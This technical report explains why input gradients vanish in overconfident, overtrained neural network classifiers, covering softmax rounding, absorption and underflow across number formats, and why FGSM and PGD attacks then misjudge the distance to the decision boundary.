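# Vanishing input gradients in overtrained neural networks and the failure of gradient-based attacks to measure the decision boundary

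## Classifiers, decision boundaries and attacks that follow the gradient

After very long training, a neural network classifier often has many inputs at which the gradient of its loss is so small that a computer records it as zero. The loss is the number that training reduces, and its gradient with respect to the input measures how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower it. Some attacks need this gradient to search for the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. If the gradient is recorded as zero, such an attack stays where it started, and its failure gives no information about where the boundary lies.

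Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) reported the effect in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, while measuring the size of decision boundaries. How common it is depends heavily on the network and the data. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) reports the share of gradients with length below 10⁻⁸, which it treats as vanished, for 10,000 ordinary test images per dataset. The share was about 59% for a standard deep network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. It was about 91% for a simpler network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only about 0.1% for a large network on ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes.

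### Logits, probabilities and the boundary

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Exponentiation preserves order, so this is also the class with the largest logit, and finding it doesn't require the softmax. Training needs the probabilities because it uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

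A very small network makes this concrete. Its inputs are images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its classes are "bright" and "dark", and it has no hidden layers:

z₁ (bright) = 2x₁ + 2x₂

z₂ (dark) = 3.5 − x₁ − 2x₂

The image (0.7, 0.7), with the label "bright", has logits 2.8 and 1.4. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the loss is −log 0.80, or about 0.22.

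The logit margin is the labelled class's logit minus the largest other logit. For images with the label "bright" it is

m(x) = z₁ − z₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5

which comes to 1.4 at (0.7, 0.7). With two classes the margin determines everything else: the probability of the labelled class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A positive margin means a correct prediction, a negative margin means a wrong one, and the decision boundary is where the margin is zero. Here that is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.5, which runs through the mid-grey image (0.5, 0.5).

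*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their logits are equal. Burfitt and colleagues instead count a point as on the boundary if inputs with different predicted classes lie arbitrarily close to it. The two definitions give the same points as long as the tied logits are the largest.

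Multiplying both logits by ten doesn't move this line or change any predicted class. But it raises the probability of "bright" at (0.7, 0.7) from 0.80 to 0.9999992 and lowers the loss there from 0.22 to less than a millionth. The overall size of the logits, or logit scale, therefore affects the loss but not the boundary.

### Two gradients of one loss

The loss depends on the weights of the network, written θ, as well as on the input. Training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights. At each step it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, averaged over a batch of examples, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

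θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where η is the learning rate. In the two-pixel network, the weight that multiplies x₁ in the "bright" logit has the value 2. At the image (0.7, 0.7) the loss has a derivative of about −0.14 with respect to that weight, so a training step on this image would increase it slightly.

The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is the derivative of the same loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. At (0.7, 0.7) it is about (−0.59, −0.79). Both entries are negative, so darkening either pixel raises the loss, and the second pixel has the larger effect. Software computes both gradients in the same backward pass. Attacks use the input gradient, which is not needed for ordinary training.

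Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two problems into one expression:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the label, δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked inputs, which is a common defence. Ordinary training uses only the outer minimisation, with δ equal to zero.

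### FGSM and PGD

An adversarial example is an input close to a correctly classified one that the network puts in a different class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a cheap way to find them, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel moves by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the two-pixel network the signs are (−1, −1). With ε = 0.1 the attack produces (0.6, 0.6), where the margin is 0.7 and the prediction is still "bright". With ε = 0.25 it produces (0.45, 0.45), where the margin is −0.35 and the prediction changes to "dark".

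FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so in principle a tiny gradient works as well as a large one. But an entry of exactly zero has a sign of zero, so FGSM leaves that pixel unchanged. If every entry of the computed gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image for any ε.

FGSM treats the loss as linear near x. The two-pixel network is an instance of logistic regression, for which Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the method is exact, meaning that no other change of the same maximum size per pixel raises the loss more. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. They explain that small changes to many pixels add up. In the two-pixel example, the weights in the margin are 3 and 4, so one step of size ε lowers the margin by 7ε. With n pixels, the drop is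 ε times n times the average size of a weight, and even small photographs have thousands of pixels.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can go astray. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. When the region is a box of half-width ε around the original image, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, PGD on the two-pixel network reaches (0.5, 0.5) after four steps and crosses the boundary on the fifth.

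Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better, which helps explain why people trust PGD as a test. But their evidence came from runs in which the loss rose and then levelled off, and the loss never rises in a run that starts where the gradient is zero.

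The number ε limits how far the attacker can move the input, and its meaning depends on how we measure distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual distance measures. The l∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, with no limit on how many values change. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an l∞ distance of 0.01 but an l2 distance of about 0.55. FGSM as written above uses l∞. In the two-pixel network, the boundary point nearest to (0.7, 0.7) in l∞ is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 0.2, while the nearest in l2 is roughly (0.53, 0.48), at a distance of 0.28.

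### What a successful or failed attack proves

Those two distances can be calculated with a line of algebra because the boundary is a straight line with a known equation. There is no similarly simple calculation for a deep network on real images. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) describes computing the distance directly as infeasible because the boundaries are complicated and non-convex, and uses attacks instead. Paiton and colleagues and Burfitt and colleagues do the same. All of this work uses attacks to measure distance, which doesn't require assuming a malicious attacker.

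A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary because logits change continuously with the input. Suppose an attack starts at x, where the margin is positive, and finds x′, where it is negative. The margin must be zero somewhere on the straight segment between them, and that point is on the boundary. So the distance from x to the boundary is at most the distance from x to x′. In the two-pixel network, the FGSM step with ε = 0.25 succeeds, so the boundary lies within 0.25 of (0.7, 0.7) in l∞. Repeatedly halving the segment and keeping the half whose ends have margins of opposite sign tightens the bound to 0.2. Paiton and colleagues use this kind of binary search to find the boundary along chosen directions in CIFAR-10 images. In a deep network the result is still only an upper bound, since the boundary may be closer in an untested direction.

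A failed attack doesn't prove that the boundary is farther away than ε. The boundary may be farther away, as it was for FGSM with ε = 0.1, or it may be close and the search went wrong. If the computer had rounded the gradient at (0.7, 0.7) to zero, FGSM would have failed at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, even though the boundary was 0.2 away. Showing that no adversarial example exists within some distance requires a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) assigns that task to verification procedures, which try to prove that there are no adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner call this approach sound but substantially harder to carry out in practice.

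Carlini and Wagner also gave an example of failed attacks misleading people. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks then succeeded on every image they tried.

The same caution applies to robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of a given size. Mądry and colleagues report 46% for their CIFAR-10 network against PGD. For each of the other 54% of images, the network definitely misclassifies either the image itself or something near it. PGD found no such error for the 46%, so a better attack can lower that figure but not raise it.

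An imperfect attack can still measure the distance to the decision boundary well if its errors are consistent. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) points out that a method that always overestimated this distance by 10% would be nearly as useful as an exact one, because the user could correct for it. An attack that stalls on zero gradients does not have consistent errors, because whether it stalls depends on the logit scale, which does not affect where the boundary is.

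### Overtraining

In this report, a network is overtrained once it has trained past the epoch (one full pass over the training data) with the lowest loss on held-out test data. An overtrained network is not necessarily less accurate, because loss can rise without the network making more mistakes. Suppose the dim image (0.3, 0.3) is labelled "bright". The two-pixel network misclassifies it, with a margin of −1.4 and a loss of 1.6. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the loss on this image to 14 but does not change the number of mistakes.

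Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, followed a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual, and recorded its loss and error on a validation set, which is held-out data for monitoring training:

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
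| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell, though not quite steadily, by over a quarter. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes. Test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) report that the mismatch grows when more of the training labels are wrong.

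Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the loss into calibration error, which is high when the predicted probabilities are overconfident or underconfident, and refinement error, which reflects how well the outputs separate the classes. The two errors reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch of lowest loss is a compromise between them. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration error in two image classifiers and in the language model Llama3-8B as it was fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, calibration error was lowest early on and then rose, while accuracy improved only marginally.

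Accuracy does not always improve with further training. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a small experiment in which validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6, and accuracy fell from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9. Not every network becomes overconfident, either. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained on a single pass through their data are often well calibrated, but that fine-tuning them with repeated passes over a smaller dataset tends to bring overconfidence back.

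## How a confident output makes the input gradient vanish

Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel network by ten shrinks its input gradient at (0.7, 0.7) from about (−0.59, −0.79) to about (−0.000025, −0.000033). In exact arithmetic, the gradient would keep shrinking as the logits grew but never reach zero. On a computer, rounding errors first change the gradient's direction and later make the gradient exactly zero.

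### The gradient as a weighted sum

For an image with label y, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative with respect to the labelled class's logit is p_y − 1, and its derivative with respect to the logit of any other class j is pⱼ. The logits in turn depend on the input, so the chain rule gives the input gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as

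∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ (sum over all j ≠ y)

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes. Dividing the first term among those classes gives a simpler form:

∇ₓL = Σ pⱼ ∇ₓ(zⱼ − z_y) (sum over all j ≠ y)

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum with one term for each wrong class. Each term is the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the labelled class's logit, multiplied by the wrong class's probability. A network that is confident in the labelled class gives the wrong classes almost no probability, so every term is small even if the logits change steeply with the input.

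With two classes there is only one term. The wrong class has probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the logit margin, and the input gradient is

∇ₓL = −∇ₓm / (1 + eᵐ)

In the two-pixel network the margin gradient ∇ₓm is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5. At (0.7, 0.7) the margin is 1.4 and the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) is 0.198, which gives the (−0.59, −0.79) above. The factor falls quickly as the margin grows:

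| Logit margin m | Factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Multiplying the logits by a number α makes the margin gradient α times longer, but it also raises the margin from m to αm, which shrinks the factor to 1 / (1 + e^(αm)). The length of the input gradient is then α|∇ₓm| / (1 + e^(αm)). This is largest when αm is about 1.28, and beyond that it falls because the exponential grows faster than α. Scaling the two-pixel network by ten lengthens its margin gradient at (0.7, 0.7) from 5 to 50, but shortens its input gradient by a factor of about 24,000.

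Having more classes changes these numbers only a little. With K classes, the total probability of the wrong classes is at most (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ. For ten classes, this total is at most nine times the two-class value, which is equivalent to lowering the margin by at most 2.2. For a thousand classes, the equivalent reduction is at most 6.9.

The gradient vanishes only at inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, which are the usual starting points for an attack. When the network is confident in a wrong class, the margin is very negative, so the factor is close to 1 and the gradient does not vanish.

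### Saturated softmax or flat logits

The two-class formula is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) may be zero because the softmax is saturated, or the margin gradient may be zero because the logits do not change around that input.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) illustrate a saturated softmax in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. They changed a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled it "radio" with a confidence of 1. When they kept optimising, the confidence stayed at 1 while the logits kept growing. They repeated this on 1,000 adversarial examples with two attacks, and the average confidence reached 100% after a few steps while the largest logit kept rising. The logits still varied with the input after the probabilities had stopped showing any change.

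Flat logits come from the hidden layers. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an incoming value a. When a is negative, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to the input don't affect it. If every unit in a layer has a negative incoming value and no connection bypasses the layer, the logits are constant around that input. Older networks often use tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(a) rounds to exactly 1 once a exceeds about 9, and software that computes the derivative as 1 − tanh²(a) then gets zero.

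If the softmax is saturated, an attack can follow the margin gradient, divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss, or use more precise arithmetic. None of these helps if the logits are flat, because the margin gradient is zero too. The attack then has to start from another point or search without gradients. Computing the margin gradient at the stalled point usually tells the two cases apart, since a non-zero result means that the softmax is saturated.

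Croce and Hein ran a version of this test on a CIFAR-10 network that others had trained to resist attacks. For the correctly classified images among 1,000 test images, they counted how many entries of the input gradient were exactly zero. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes no prediction, and the attack became much more effective. If the logits had been flat, they would have stayed flat after the division, so the softmax caused the zero gradients.

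### Small, misdirected, then zero

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as 24 significant binary digits and an exponent. This gives about seven decimal digits of precision for very small numbers as well as large ones, so a factor of 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ can be stored accurately. But when the computer adds such a number to a much larger one, rounding can remove some or all of the smaller number's digits.

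*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) describes this error, called absorption, in terms of exponents. Before adding two numbers, the computer shifts the digits of the smaller one to line them up with the larger. If the exponents differ by at least the number of digits available, all the smaller number's digits are lost and the sum equals the larger number.

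Softmax code is exposed to absorption because of the way it avoids overflow, the opposite problem of numbers that are too large to represent. In 32 bits, exp(z) overflows when z exceeds about 88.7. Standard code therefore subtracts the largest logit from all of them first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The largest exponential is then exactly 1. If it belongs to the labelled class, a two-class softmax computes

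p_y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the loss gradient needs p_y − 1 for the labelled class and 1 − p_y for the other.

This works reasonably well up to a margin of about 16, as the gradient is small but points in the right direction. Accuracy falls before that limit because subtracting two nearly equal numbers makes their rounding error large relative to the result. At a margin of 14, the true value of 1 − p_y is about 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and rounding can shift the computed value by several per cent.

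Above about 16, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto and colleagues put the limit at 2⁻²³, which corresponds to a margin of 15.9. With the usual rounding to the nearest number it is 2⁻²⁴, or a margin of 16.6. The computed p_y is then 1, the loss is 0, and the labelled class's term in the gradient is 0. Software computes the other class's probability separately, as e⁻ᵐ divided by 1, and that stays accurate. The computed input gradient is therefore

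Σ pⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ instead of Σ pⱼ (∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓz_y)

An attack that follows this gradient raises the wrong classes' logits but does not account for the effect on the labelled class's logit. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) describes the same failure in standard implementations, where at high confidence the gradient for the dominant logit is zero but the gradients for the other logits are not.

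This can send an attack the wrong way. Take the two-pixel network and add 3x₁ to both logits, which changes neither the margin nor the probabilities. Then multiply both by 20:

z₁ (bright) = 100x₁ + 40x₂

z₂ (dark) = 70 + 40x₁ − 40x₂

The boundary is the same line as before, 0.2 away from (0.7, 0.7) in l∞, and the margin at that image is 28. The true input gradient has signs (−1, −1), so FGSM should darken both pixels. In 32-bit arithmetic, only the "dark" logit contributes to the computed gradient, which has signs (+1, −1). With ε = 0.25, FGSM therefore brightens the first pixel, darkens the second and ends at (0.95, 0.45), where the margin is still 23 and the prediction is still "bright". PGD with the same ε and steps of 0.05 ends at the same point, because the margin never falls below 16.6 on the way.

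The failure depends on the 3x₁ term that the two logits share. Without it, the gradient of the "dark" logit is proportional to (−1, −2), which happens to have the right signs, and FGSM succeeds. Two networks that output identical probabilities for every input can therefore respond differently to the same attack.

Underflow occurs when e⁻ᵐ itself is too small to represent. The smallest 32-bit number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which corresponds to a margin of 87.3. Subnormal numbers extend the range down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but they lose precision as they get smaller. Some software and hardware replace subnormals with zero because they are slow to process, which makes the gradient exactly zero for margins above about 87. Otherwise the gradient stays nonzero, with falling precision, up to a margin of about 103. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026)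 gives 103.28 as the 32-bit threshold. Multiplying the original two-pixel logits by 100 gives a margin of 140 at (0.7, 0.7), and FGSM and PGD then return the image unchanged. The network that Croce and Hein tested probably had margins in this range too, since almost all of its gradient entries were exactly zero.

However, researchers also count some nonzero gradients as vanished. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, for example, used a cut-off length of 10⁻⁸. With two classes and a margin gradient of length 1, this cut-off corresponds to a margin of about 18, where a 32-bit gradient is misdirected but far from underflow.

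Details of the attack can move these limits:

- If the software averages the loss over a batch of 1,000 images, it divides each image's gradient by 1,000, so underflow happens at a margin about 7 lower.
- An attack that adds the raw gradient to the image, without taking its sign, can stall much earlier. Near 0.7, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so adding 10⁻⁹ to a pixel does nothing.
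- Attacks that use l2 distance often divide the gradient by its length first. A straightforward calculation of the length squares each entry, and the squares underflow when the entries are smaller than about 4 × 10⁻²³. With a margin gradient of ordinary size, this happens at a margin of roughly 50.

### Why accurate probabilities don't guarantee an accurate gradient

A softmax output can be accurate while the loss gradient computed from it is wrong, and numerical analysts have mostly judged softmax code by its output. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, analysed the rounding errors of the usual formulas. They concluded that underflow is harmless when the lost terms are negligible next to the rest of the sum, and that code can safely add a tiny sum of exponentials to 1 when it computes the softmax. Both conclusions are right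 for the probabilities. At a margin of 28, a computed p_y of 1 is wrong by less than one part in a trillion. But the loss gradient depends on 1 − p_y, which is then computed as 0, a relative error of 100%.

The logarithm has the same problem, and Blanchard and colleagues do guard against it. When z is tiny, log(1 + z) should be close to z, but a computer that forms 1 + z first gets log 1, which is 0. They use the standard library function log1p, which computes the result accurately without forming the sum. Barron and colleagues apply the same idea to the gradient by rewriting the softmax and the loss with log1p and related functions. Their version restores accurate gradients in 16, 32 and 64 bits, and the derivatives with respect to the logits again add up to zero, as they should. In the example above, it would give FGSM the correct signs. However, it can't prevent underflow, and it doesn't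 make the gradient larger than its exact value, which is still tiny.

The first version of Barron and colleagues' code also had a fault. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports a test with two logits, 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸, in which that version returned "not a number" for every entry of the gradient. The built-in softmax in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, returned all zeros. Barron and colleagues have since corrected their code. For someone running an attack, "not a number" is arguably a better failure than zeros, because it is hard to mistake for a sign that the network is robust.

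Schröder and colleagues studied language models that use ALiBi, a method that lowers a model's attention to more distant words. The attention weights also come from a softmax, and at long distances they underflow to zero. Preventing the underflow made no measurable difference to the performance of their small models. They suggest that preventing it may matter more in training, because a tiny non-zero weight still passes back a gradient and an exact zero does not, but they did not test this.

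### 16-bit and 64-bit formats

Other number formats have the same three ranges with different limits. The 16-bit format fp16 has 11 significant binary digits and a narrow range of exponents. Bfloat16, also 16 bits, has only 8 digits but nearly the same range as a 32-bit number. The table gives the two-class margin at which each limit takes effect, calculated from the format parameters that Blanchard and colleagues list.

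| Format | Labelled class's term lost above | Gradient zero above (subnormals dropped) | Gradient zero above (subnormals kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| fp16 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708 | 744 |

For the example with a margin of 28, the gradient is accurate in 64 bits and FGSM crosses the boundary. The gradient points the wrong way in 32 bits and in bfloat16, and is zero in fp16. Bfloat16 is awkward because it has a wide range of margins, from about 6 to 87, where the gradient is non-zero, and so looks usable, but lacks the labelled class's term.

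Switching to 64 bits is an easy check on a suspicious result, but it only roughly doubles the margin at which absorption starts, and a network with a margin of 140 is still well past that. Converting only the finished gradient to 64 bits does not help, because the information is already lost. Software that mixes formats often computes the softmax in 32 bits and the rest of the network in 16. Absorption then starts at a larger margin, but if the gradient passes back through fp16 layers, it can underflow there at a margin of about 17.

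### Losses computed from clipped probabilities

Some code computes the loss from probabilities instead of logits. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, it first clips each probability to a range just inside 0 and 1. The best-known example is the deep learning library Keras. Its *Probabilistic metrics* documentation gives the range as 10⁻⁷ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, and its *Probabilistic losses* documentation shows that binary cross-entropy takes probabilities by default.

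The documentation doesn't discuss gradients, but their behavior follows from the clipping. A clipped value stays constant when the original value changes, so its derivative is zero. With a single correct label, the loss depends only on the clipped p_y. Once p_y exceeds 1 − 10⁻⁷, the whole input gradient is exactly zero, including the wrong classes' terms that would survive absorption. With two classes this happens at a margin of about 16.1, compared with 87 or 103 for a 32-bit loss computed from logits. Using 64 bits doesn't change the 16.1, because it depends on the clipping constant.

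Keras often avoids this in practice. An older version of its source code, in a copy hosted on Gitea, contains the clip but skips it when the code can recover the logits behind the softmax probabilities. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to prevent the loss from collapsing to zero during training. At first, only the softmax activation function saved its logits, according to *Fix for Keras Softmax layer gradient underflow*, a code change by the developer hertschuh that made the separate Softmax layer save them too. The clip can still make the gradient zero early when attack code receives only probabilities, for example from a network with a custom output layer.

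### Relative error in the four phases of an attack

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works out when rounding errors should affect an attack. It distinguishes untargeted attacks, which try to lower the probability of the labelled class, from targeted attacks, which try to raise the probability of a chosen wrong class. Attacks often continue after crossing the decision boundary, so each kind has a phase before it succeeds and a phase after.

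They sort the logits from largest to smallest and rewrite the gradient as a sum over the gaps between neighbours. The gap between the top two matters most, since closing it changes the prediction. Writing p₁ for the probability of the top class, its coefficient in each phase is:

| Phase | Top class | Coefficient | As the network becomes more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, before success | The labelled class | 1 − p₁ | Falls to 0 |
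| Untargeted, after success | A wrong class | p₁ | Rises to 1 |
| Targeted, before success | Any class but the target | p₁ | Rises to 1 |
| Targeted, after success | The target | 1 − p₁ | Falls to 0 |

For a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded, Yu and colleagues give the coefficient as p₁ minus the probability of the target class. Expanding the sum gives p₁ alone, but the difference is negligible when the network is confident.

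The gradient thus vanishes whenever the class in the loss is already the confident prediction. An untargeted attack starts in this position, so it has no direction to follow, whereas a targeted attack reaches it only after succeeding. The choice of loss matters even with two classes, where both attacks aim for the same result. In the two-pixel network with a margin of 140, the gradient of −log p(bright) is zero in 32-bit arithmetic, while the gradient of log p(dark) is the full −∇ₓm.

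For an untargeted attack before success, Yu and colleagues bound the relative error of the main term by

ε_max / ( c (1 − p₁) |∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)| )

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits before scaling, c is a constant that multiplies all the logits before the softmax, and p₁ is computed after that scaling. The largest rounding error they allow for, ε_max, is 2⁻¹⁰ in 16 bits, 2⁻²³ in 32 bits and 2⁻⁵² in 64 bits. If the term underflows, they set its relative error to 1, meaning all of it is lost.

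For the original two-pixel network scaled by ten, the 32-bit bound at (0.7, 0.7) is about 0.3%. When the network is scaled by twenty, the bound is about 1,700 times the size of the term, so it no longer guarantees anything. With two classes, c = 1 and a margin gradient of length 1, the bound reaches 100% at margins of about 6.9, 15.9 and 36 in the three formats, close to where absorption begins.

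The bound is smallest when c(1 − p₁) is largest. With two classes, this happens when the logits are scaled to a margin of about 1.28, which also gives the longest input gradient. Yu and colleagues base a rescaled attack loss on this result.

Their bound treats the rounding error as the same for numbers of any size. Floating-point errors usually shrink with the number, so this assumption is realistic only where the code computes 1 − p₁ by subtracting p₁ from 1. The bound describes the labelled class's term in standard code well, but it would greatly overstate the error in code that avoids the subtraction, like that of Barron and colleagues.

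Yu and colleagues also call rounding error a fundamental reason why attacks on cross-entropy overestimate robustness. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they compare robust accuracy under different losses, and only for untargeted attacks. With more than two classes, rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which would alter the direction of the attack even in exact arithmetic. A rescaled loss could therefore do better for reasons other than rounding. Running the same cross-entropy attack in 32 and 64 bits would be a more direct test, at least for margins below about 37.

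## Why longer training makes the gradient smaller

A larger margin m lowers the cross-entropy loss even on images that the network already classifies correctly. Training therefore keeps raising margins long after predictions have stopped changing, which shrinks the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ).

Suppose the two-pixel network has two training images, (0.7, 0.7) with the label "bright" and (0.3, 0.3) with the label "dark". Both have a margin of 1.4 and a loss of 0.22. Doubling the logits lowers both losses to 0.06, and tripling them lowers both to 0.015. Increasing the scale always lowers the loss further, so no scale minimizes it.

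If the training set also contains (0.4, 0.4) with the label "bright", the network misclassifies that image with a margin of −0.7, and scaling up the logits raises its loss. The total loss over the three images is then lowest when the logits are about 1.1 times their original size. The logits can therefore grow without limit by scaling only if the network classifies every training image correctly. Large networks often reach that point. The CIFAR-10 network that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs misclassified 4% of its training images at epoch 50, 0.07% at epoch 400 and none at epoch 2,000.

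Prieto and colleagues call this scaling naïve loss minimisation. In small networks that had reached 100% training accuracy, they compared each weight update with the direction that only scales the weights up. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers.

### Logarithmic growth in linear classifiers

The margin grows more slowly as training continues, because the weight gradient contains the same shrinking factor as the input gradient. With one training image, each step raises the margin m by an amount roughly proportional to e⁻ᵐ. The margin therefore grows like log t after t steps, so each extra unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

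Soudry and colleagues proved that the same rate holds for a whole dataset under these assumptions:

- The classifier is linear. It has no hidden layers, computes a single score wᵀx and predicts the class from its sign.
- Some weight vector classifies all the training points correctly.
- The loss is smooth and decreasing, and its slope falls off exponentially at large margins, as the slope of cross-entropy does.
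- Training uses plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a small fixed learning rate and no penalty on the weights.

From any starting point, the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. Its boundary is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t.

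The weights converge to the direction of ŵ because each training point contributes to the weight gradient in proportion to e⁻ᵐ, where m is the point's margin. As the margins grow, the points with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and the weights end up as a weighted sum of those points alone, which is also the condition that defines ŵ.

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of the weights approaches ŵ much more slowly, with an error of about 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version of this result for several classes with cross-entropy loss. But the direction depends on the training algorithm. In their simulations, gradient descent with momentum approached the maximum-margin boundary, while the optimiser Adam reached a different boundary that also made no training errors.

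### How fast the input gradient decays

Soudry and colleagues do not calculate input gradients, but their theorem gives enough information to do so. The training points closest to the boundary have a margin of about log t. Consider any other input whose margin is k times as large. In a linear classifier, this input is also k times as far from the boundary. Its margin gradient is w(t), which has length |ŵ| log t, so the two-class formula gives

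|∇ₓL| ≈ |ŵ| log t / (1 + tᵏ) ≈ |ŵ| t⁻ᵏ log t

After a million steps, log t is 13.8. With |ŵ| = 1, the gradient lengths are:

| k | Margin | Length of input gradient | Result in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Right direction, with errors of up to several per cent |
| 3 | 41.4 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Labelled class's term lost |
| 7 | 96.7 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | Zero if subnormals are dropped, imprecise otherwise |

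This ignores ρ(t). When ρ(t) is bounded, it can change the gradient by a constant factor, which may be large, but it cannot change the power of t.

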